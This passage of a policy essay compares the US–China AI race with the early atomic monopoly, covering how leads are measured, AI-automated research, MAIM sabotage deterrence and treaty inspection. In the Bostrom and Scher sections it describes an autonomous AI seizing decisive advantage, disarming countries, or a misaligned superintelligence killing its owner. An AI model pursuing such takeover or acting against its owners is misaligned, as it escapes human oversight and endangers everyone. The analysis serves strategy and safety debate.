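The two refutations are weaker evidence about leads between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, hire from the same pool of researchers, and can buy the same chips. Their near-tie shows how quickly a lead can disappear when the inputs are about equal, whereas a Chinese company has fewer chips and sometimes lacks access to the best American models. A country's lead is also more stable than a company's. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the United States' lead over China stays the same. But having several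 leading companies also gives foreign spies more targets, and they need to break into only the least secure one.

### Measuring the gap

A single explosion, detectable from far away, showed that the Soviet Union had the bomb. No single event shows that one AI developer has caught up with another, because a model may equal its rival at programming but trail it in mathematics. A lead in time can only be measured on a particular test, as the delay between the leader reaching some level and the follower matching it, and it will differ from test to test.

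| Comparison | Estimate | Kind of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models, October 2026 | 3–6 months | Time |
| The same, if distillation ends | up to 9 months | Time (forecast) |
| Best closed and best open-weight models | some months | Time |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times the capacity | Stock |
| World's largest site and Horinger | about 2 years | Time |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 times the capacity | Stock |

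The first two estimates come from the DeepSeek discussions. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure, but that figure probably comes from the same discussions and should not count as a separate estimate. The figure for open-weight models measures how long it takes before anyone with the hardware can run a model as good as today's best product. The last three rows measure inputs, which, like the calcium from Bitterfeld, are better evidence of a programme's size than of when it will succeed.

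Satellite images can show cooling towers but not what a company is training. The strongest models may also be unreleased. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an unreleased research version of its model Claude that had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but had made progress on a related problem. In November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a mathematician at the company released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

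Even experts can end up comparing a public model with a private one. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 21 October 2026), Fortnow wrote that Claude was "maybe not as good at proving theorems as the unreleased OpenAI model". He was judging OpenAI by a private model's results, including several hundred papers released that month, and Anthropic by a product he could use himself. According to Anthropic, its own internal model had found how to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis five days before Fortnow's piece.

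The lead between finished models equals the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the follower did. Suppose an American company finishes a model and holds it for four months before releasing it. Three months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally good model that it had held for one month. The releases are three months apart, but the lead was six months (3 + 4 − 1). Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited, and these delays can be as long as the lead they are trying to measure.

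A lead in released AI models is easier to measure than the atomic lead was. Chinese and American developers can test each other's new models on the day they go on sale. Neither Stalin nor Truman could examine the other side's weapons, and American forecasts of the Soviet bomb were wrong by years. An error that large about released models is hard to imagine now.

### AI that does AI research

A stored atomic bomb did not speed up work on the next one, but an AI model might speed up work on its successor, because AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning experiments, and models can do some of each. If better models make research faster, the leading developer improves faster than the one behind.

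This would not necessarily widen a lead in time. In an invented example, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. The rival follows the same path six months later.

| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
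| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The rival is six months behind throughout, but by the last row those six months separate models of very different ability. The delay stays the same under any pattern of acceleration, as long as each developer's pace depends only on how good its own AI is, because the rival then repeats the leader's path six months later.

The lead in time grows if the rival also has fewer chips, because automated researchers and their experiments both need chips to run. If the rival takes twice as long as the leader for every doubling, it reaches a capability of 16 in month 51, which is 28.5 months after the leader. Imitation shortens the lead, since a rival that can steal or distil the leader's models does not have to repeat all of the leader's research.

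Some evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. Anthropic says its model found the core of its refutation with no human input, which shows that AI can do original technical work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought it more likely than not that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal.

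AI models have done less well in direct tests of their ability to do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results.

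These findings are compatible with AI's success in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little time or computing power, so a model can try many ideas and find out which ones work. A new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and chips, and a small experiment may give misleading results. The tests also used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are better evidence about the middle of 2026 than about 2027. At present AI probably speeds up the programming in AI research more than the choice of what to try, so the research as a whole would speed up less than the programming does.

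The size of any feedback will also depend on what companies sell. If a company offers its best research model to the public, rivals can use it to speed up their own work. To gain a lasting advantage, the company would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue, which would also make its lead much harder for outsiders to measure.

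## Whether an AI lead could be used or traded away

A company that kept its best research model to itself would still have to find a use for it before rivals caught up. The United States had the same problem with the bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws on the American monopoly in his arguments about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

### Bostrom's argument

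In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises his view that a fast takeoff makes this more likely, because a project only a short time ahead would then have a much more capable system. The winner could form a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

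Bostrom thinks the United States had a chance to use its lead to dominate other countries in the 1940s. Dialogue Review sets out his reasons why states hold back and why an AI might not. People rarely stake everything on an even bet. Any group that seizes power has to fear its own factions. And the United States would have lost many lives, a lot of money and much public support in a war of conquest. A single AI system might have no factions and no aversion to risk, and it might be able to disarm other countries without killing anyone.

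The choice between war and peace can depend on attitude to risk. Suppose a state controls 30 percent of the world's resources and could start a war that would leave it with either everything or nothing, at even odds. On average it would end up with 50 percent, so an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would fight. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, each addition matters less than the last. Peace is then worth √0.3, or about 0.55, and war is worth 0.5, so the state would stay at peace.

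All of these reasons concern the will to use an advantage, but the United States probably did not have a decisive one. It had only 13 bombs in mid-1947, and an AI with no fear of risk would have had no more. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a state with the means to dominate the world would do. The argument also applies only to an AI that acts on its own. If people control the AI, their caution and quarrels still matter.

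In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes that a small group could get so far ahead. He argues that the owners of a new technology would usually sell it, and it would spread. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a company with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase. His objection is weaker against companies of that size, though a hundredfold increase that no rival matched would still be extraordinary.

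### From software to force

The United States wasted much of its nuclear lead because it was slow to turn it into military power. The owner of an AI model can copy it immediately onto every suitable chip it has, but how quickly those copies add military power depends on the weapon. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a nuclear weapon needs fissile material and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. New conventional weapons need factories, electricity and trained forces, which nobody can copy the way they copy a model.

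Suppose a new type of drone takes two years to design and three more to build and bring into service. An AI that designs ten times as fast would cut the total from 5 years to 3.2. A rival that gets an equally good AI six months later and builds at the same speed would have the drone six months later, but a rival with better factories could have it first.

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, makes a similar point about whole economies. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb such technologies often matters more than whether it invented them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are more worried. They think the main danger is a state that can keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals, rather than any single weapon. To give a state that ability, AI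 would have to speed up production and training as well as research. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because the size of the gap matters more than who gets there first.

### Whether AI favours the attacker

A lead of a few months would probably be most useful in cyberattacks, where turning a better model into a usable weapon takes the least work. But AI can also help the defender, who has the source code and can repair the flaws it finds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that defence may win eventually, but expects a period in which AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured. A lead makes that period more dangerous for the follower, because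 the leader's model may find flaws that the follower's model misses, which may tip the balance towards attack even if AI favours defence between equals.

Scher and colleagues suggest that with biological weapons, attack might stay much cheaper than defence. An attacker needs one laboratory, while a defender may have to vaccinate millions of people. But a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, so it is a poor weapon for a government that wants to rule the world.

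Rehman expects AI to help both in hiding conventional and nuclear weapons and in finding them. It might locate a submarine from tiny temperature changes in the sea, but it could also steer underwater drones that imitate submarines. He thinks any lead in this contest may be brief and hard to judge at the time.

### A rival with nuclear weapons

Russia and China have nuclear arsenals, which the Soviet Union lacked during the monopoly. According to Lawfare, it is easy to imagine the first country with human-level AI winning any conventional war, but deterrence theory holds that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still restrain it. In terms of the usable window, the damage the rival can do in return (R) is from the start more than the leader would accept.

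To create a window for using its lead, the leader would have to disarm its rival. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, argues that even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal would not be good enough. If the rival had a hypothetical 600 warheads, 30 would survive, probably more than the Soviet Union could have delivered at the end of 1951. For an even chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each one. This calculation treats every warhead as a separate target, although missing one submarine would leave many warheads intact.

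*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists two other possibilities. The leader could build defences against every means of delivery, including smuggling, or advance in steps so small that the rival never found a good moment to retaliate. Both are conceivable, but a leader could not safely test either in advance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the danger seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but even they call undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar", according to the summary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*.

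### Private owners, customers and control

Truman's government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, but private companies hold the American lead in AI. A government that wanted to use the lead would need the companies' cooperation. Rehman thinks Washington could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it in a war. Christiano thinks a dominant AI company would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with seizing the world's resources.

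These companies also have customers, whereas Truman could have stopped making bombs without any business losing sales. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for them was about $10 billion, and he estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger.

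Another difference is that an AI system might not do what its owner intends. Scher argues that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill its owner along with everyone else, so building it first would bring no advantage. A cautious leader would have to use part of its lead for testing. If it led by six months and testing took four, it would have two months left. According to Hatz, Ord expects rivals to stay close behind and rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

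*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that a state has reason to race to build superintelligence if the first one brings a decisive military advantage and governments know it. Those same conditions also give rivals a strong reason to stop that state.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a policy of "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each great power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to giving a rival control of superintelligence. Sabotage could start with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

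Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM, despite a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, relies on stopping a project, not on retaliating for an attack. That makes it closer to Groves's idea, in January 1946, of destroying a rival's atomic plants. Groves's successors did not know where many of the plants were. The largest data centres are much easier to find, and their size and heat make them hard to put underground, but it is harder to tell from outside what they are being used for.

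The threat also has to work in time. Let D be the time a state needs to detect a recursion, E the time it needs to decide and act, and T the time from the start of the recursion to superintelligence. Sabotage can succeed only if

D + E < T.

A state that takes 60 days to notice and 30 days to act is in time if T is six months, but not if T is three weeks. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, argues that T could be days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections of T range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers.

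Another critic, Peter Wildeford, doubts that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. Their proposal therefore works only if the takeoff is fast enough to make a small lead decisive but slow enough for the rival to interrupt it. This is possible, but nobody knows whether it is likely.

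Detection may be the weakest part of the plan. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country that stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service could look as if it were racing.

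The first 111 alerts from the American atomic detection system were false, but they did little harm because analysts could check air samples before anyone acted. Rehman expects no equivalent of those samples for superintelligence. Suppose spies catch 90 percent of real recursions and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. If the chance of a recursion in a given year is 10 percent, two-thirds of warnings are correct. If the chance is 2 percent, only about a quarter are correct, and any of the false ones could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

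In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up a project loses about as much as it would if a rival wrecked it, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. If success is worth 100 units and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, a state that goes ahead can still expect to gain 20 units on average. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to do more than 25 units of harm beyond the loss of the project (0.8 × 25 = 20).

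Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that threats could steer it towards less risky methods. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some delay, but the protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

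### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose halting the AI race by international agreement. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been over the limit. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one group would have to move them into monitored buildings. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, possibly for decades.

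Their plan assumes that the American lead is too short to use for safety. They write that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty would have to cover the whole world.

The limits would also become less effective over time, because researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods. They expect the ban to be unpopular, and Scher says verifying it looks hard.

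Timing is a problem for this plan too. It was presented as sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in 2025, but it mainly controls training. Once someone has trained a model that can largely automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people run that model, which would require much more intrusive inspection. If the forecasters who expect such models in 2027 are right, governments have very little time to adopt the simpler version.

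Critics object that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This reply will persuade those who already expect superintelligence soon, but not those who think it is far off and would have to accept the surveillance now. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist.

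*The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, argues that the United States and its allies should first stay ahead and use the margin to get through the dangerous period safely, then lead an effort to stop the technology from spreading. This assumes the lead is long enough to devote part of it to safety, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of three to six months unless takeoff widens it.

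### A Baruch Plan for AI

According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal idea of putting a dangerous technology under international control. They also propose an agreement, modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would allow limited spread of advanced AI in return for rules on its use and a share of the benefits.

Such plans require the leader to give something up while it is still ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that this is when rivals are least likely to trust the offer. They say the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the 1968 treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this view, an AI agreement needs near parity, and a lead of only a few months may already be close enough.

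Even near parity, the two sides could disagree about what they were giving up. In 1946 American and Soviet officials could disagree widely about when the Soviet bomb would arrive. Today's governments could agree that the lead is six months and still disagree about takeoff speed. An American who expects a slow takeoff would see little loss in stopping, but one who expects a fast takeoff may think he is giving up control of the future.

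China might also object to Scher and colleagues' treaty. They list the loss of the American lead as one of its drawbacks, but the existing American models would stay in use, and Chinese companies could no longer train better ones. A Chinese official could see that as similar to what the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union.

### What inspectors would look for

| | Atomic control in 1946 | A treaty on AI training |
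|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium | AI chips |
| Source of the input | Mines in many countries, and deposits nobody had found | About three factories for the main processors |
| Large facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres that use as much power as a town |
| Hard to find | Small diversions, or a plant inside an ordinary factory | Small groups of chips, copied models, research |
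| Hard to judge | What a government means to do with its plutonium | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one |

The supply of chips is easier to monitor than the supply of uranium was. According to Scher and colleagues, a few factories make almost all the processors, and companies often announce where their large data centres are. Inspectors in 1946 would have discovered Soviet targets for American bombers, whereas AI inspectors would be more likely to learn how a rival trains its models. Scher and colleagues accept that some secrets could leak.

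Inspectors would have more trouble checking how chips are used, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* addressed a similar problem with reactors by proposing international ownership. Scher instead describes several technical checks. Inspectors could rerun a small part of the computation to see whether the owner had reported it truthfully. Chips could also report their own use, but present chips are not secure enough for this.

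Another option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, so that they can run models but not train large ones together. This resembles the 1946 proposal to "denature" reactor fuel, and it could fail too if developers find better ways to train models over slow connections.

A government could also seize a monitored data centre and start training a model. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that pace, the 81,000 H100 equivalents at Huawei's Horinger data centre could complete a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three and a half hours, and one a hundred times larger in two weeks. A seized reactor of the Hanford type would have needed about a month to make the plutonium for one bomb, so other countries would have less time to respond than in 1946. A hidden group of 16 chips, however, would need about two years to reach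 the limit.

Researchers disagree about whether inspection could be good enough. Hatz reports that Baker (2023) thinks it could become as manageable as nuclear inspection if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom she also reviews, caution that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear equivalent. Baker's case is strongest for large training runs. Such inspections would do little to stop a government from secretly running a model it has already trained or stolen.

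### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz's central finding is that several uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons need only some common ground, though researchers usually justify it by pointing to similarities. Some works use nuclear concepts such as deterrence to describe how the two cases differ. Others look for policies that would fail, as in the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz also thinks the radical plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss radical plans now.

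The first two uses are easier to defend than the third. A bold proposal may get a hearing because someone made a similar one in 1946, but that doesn't show whether it would work, and the same years also supply precedents for preventive war. Hatz's review shows how scholars use the comparison but doesn't show whether it has led to better decisions. She also notes that AI may change faster than researchers can choose the right period to study. Early works looked mostly at the 1940s, while many later ones examine the inspections and treaties that followed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out a more basic difficulty, that anyone who studies the early control of the bomb has only one case to learn from.
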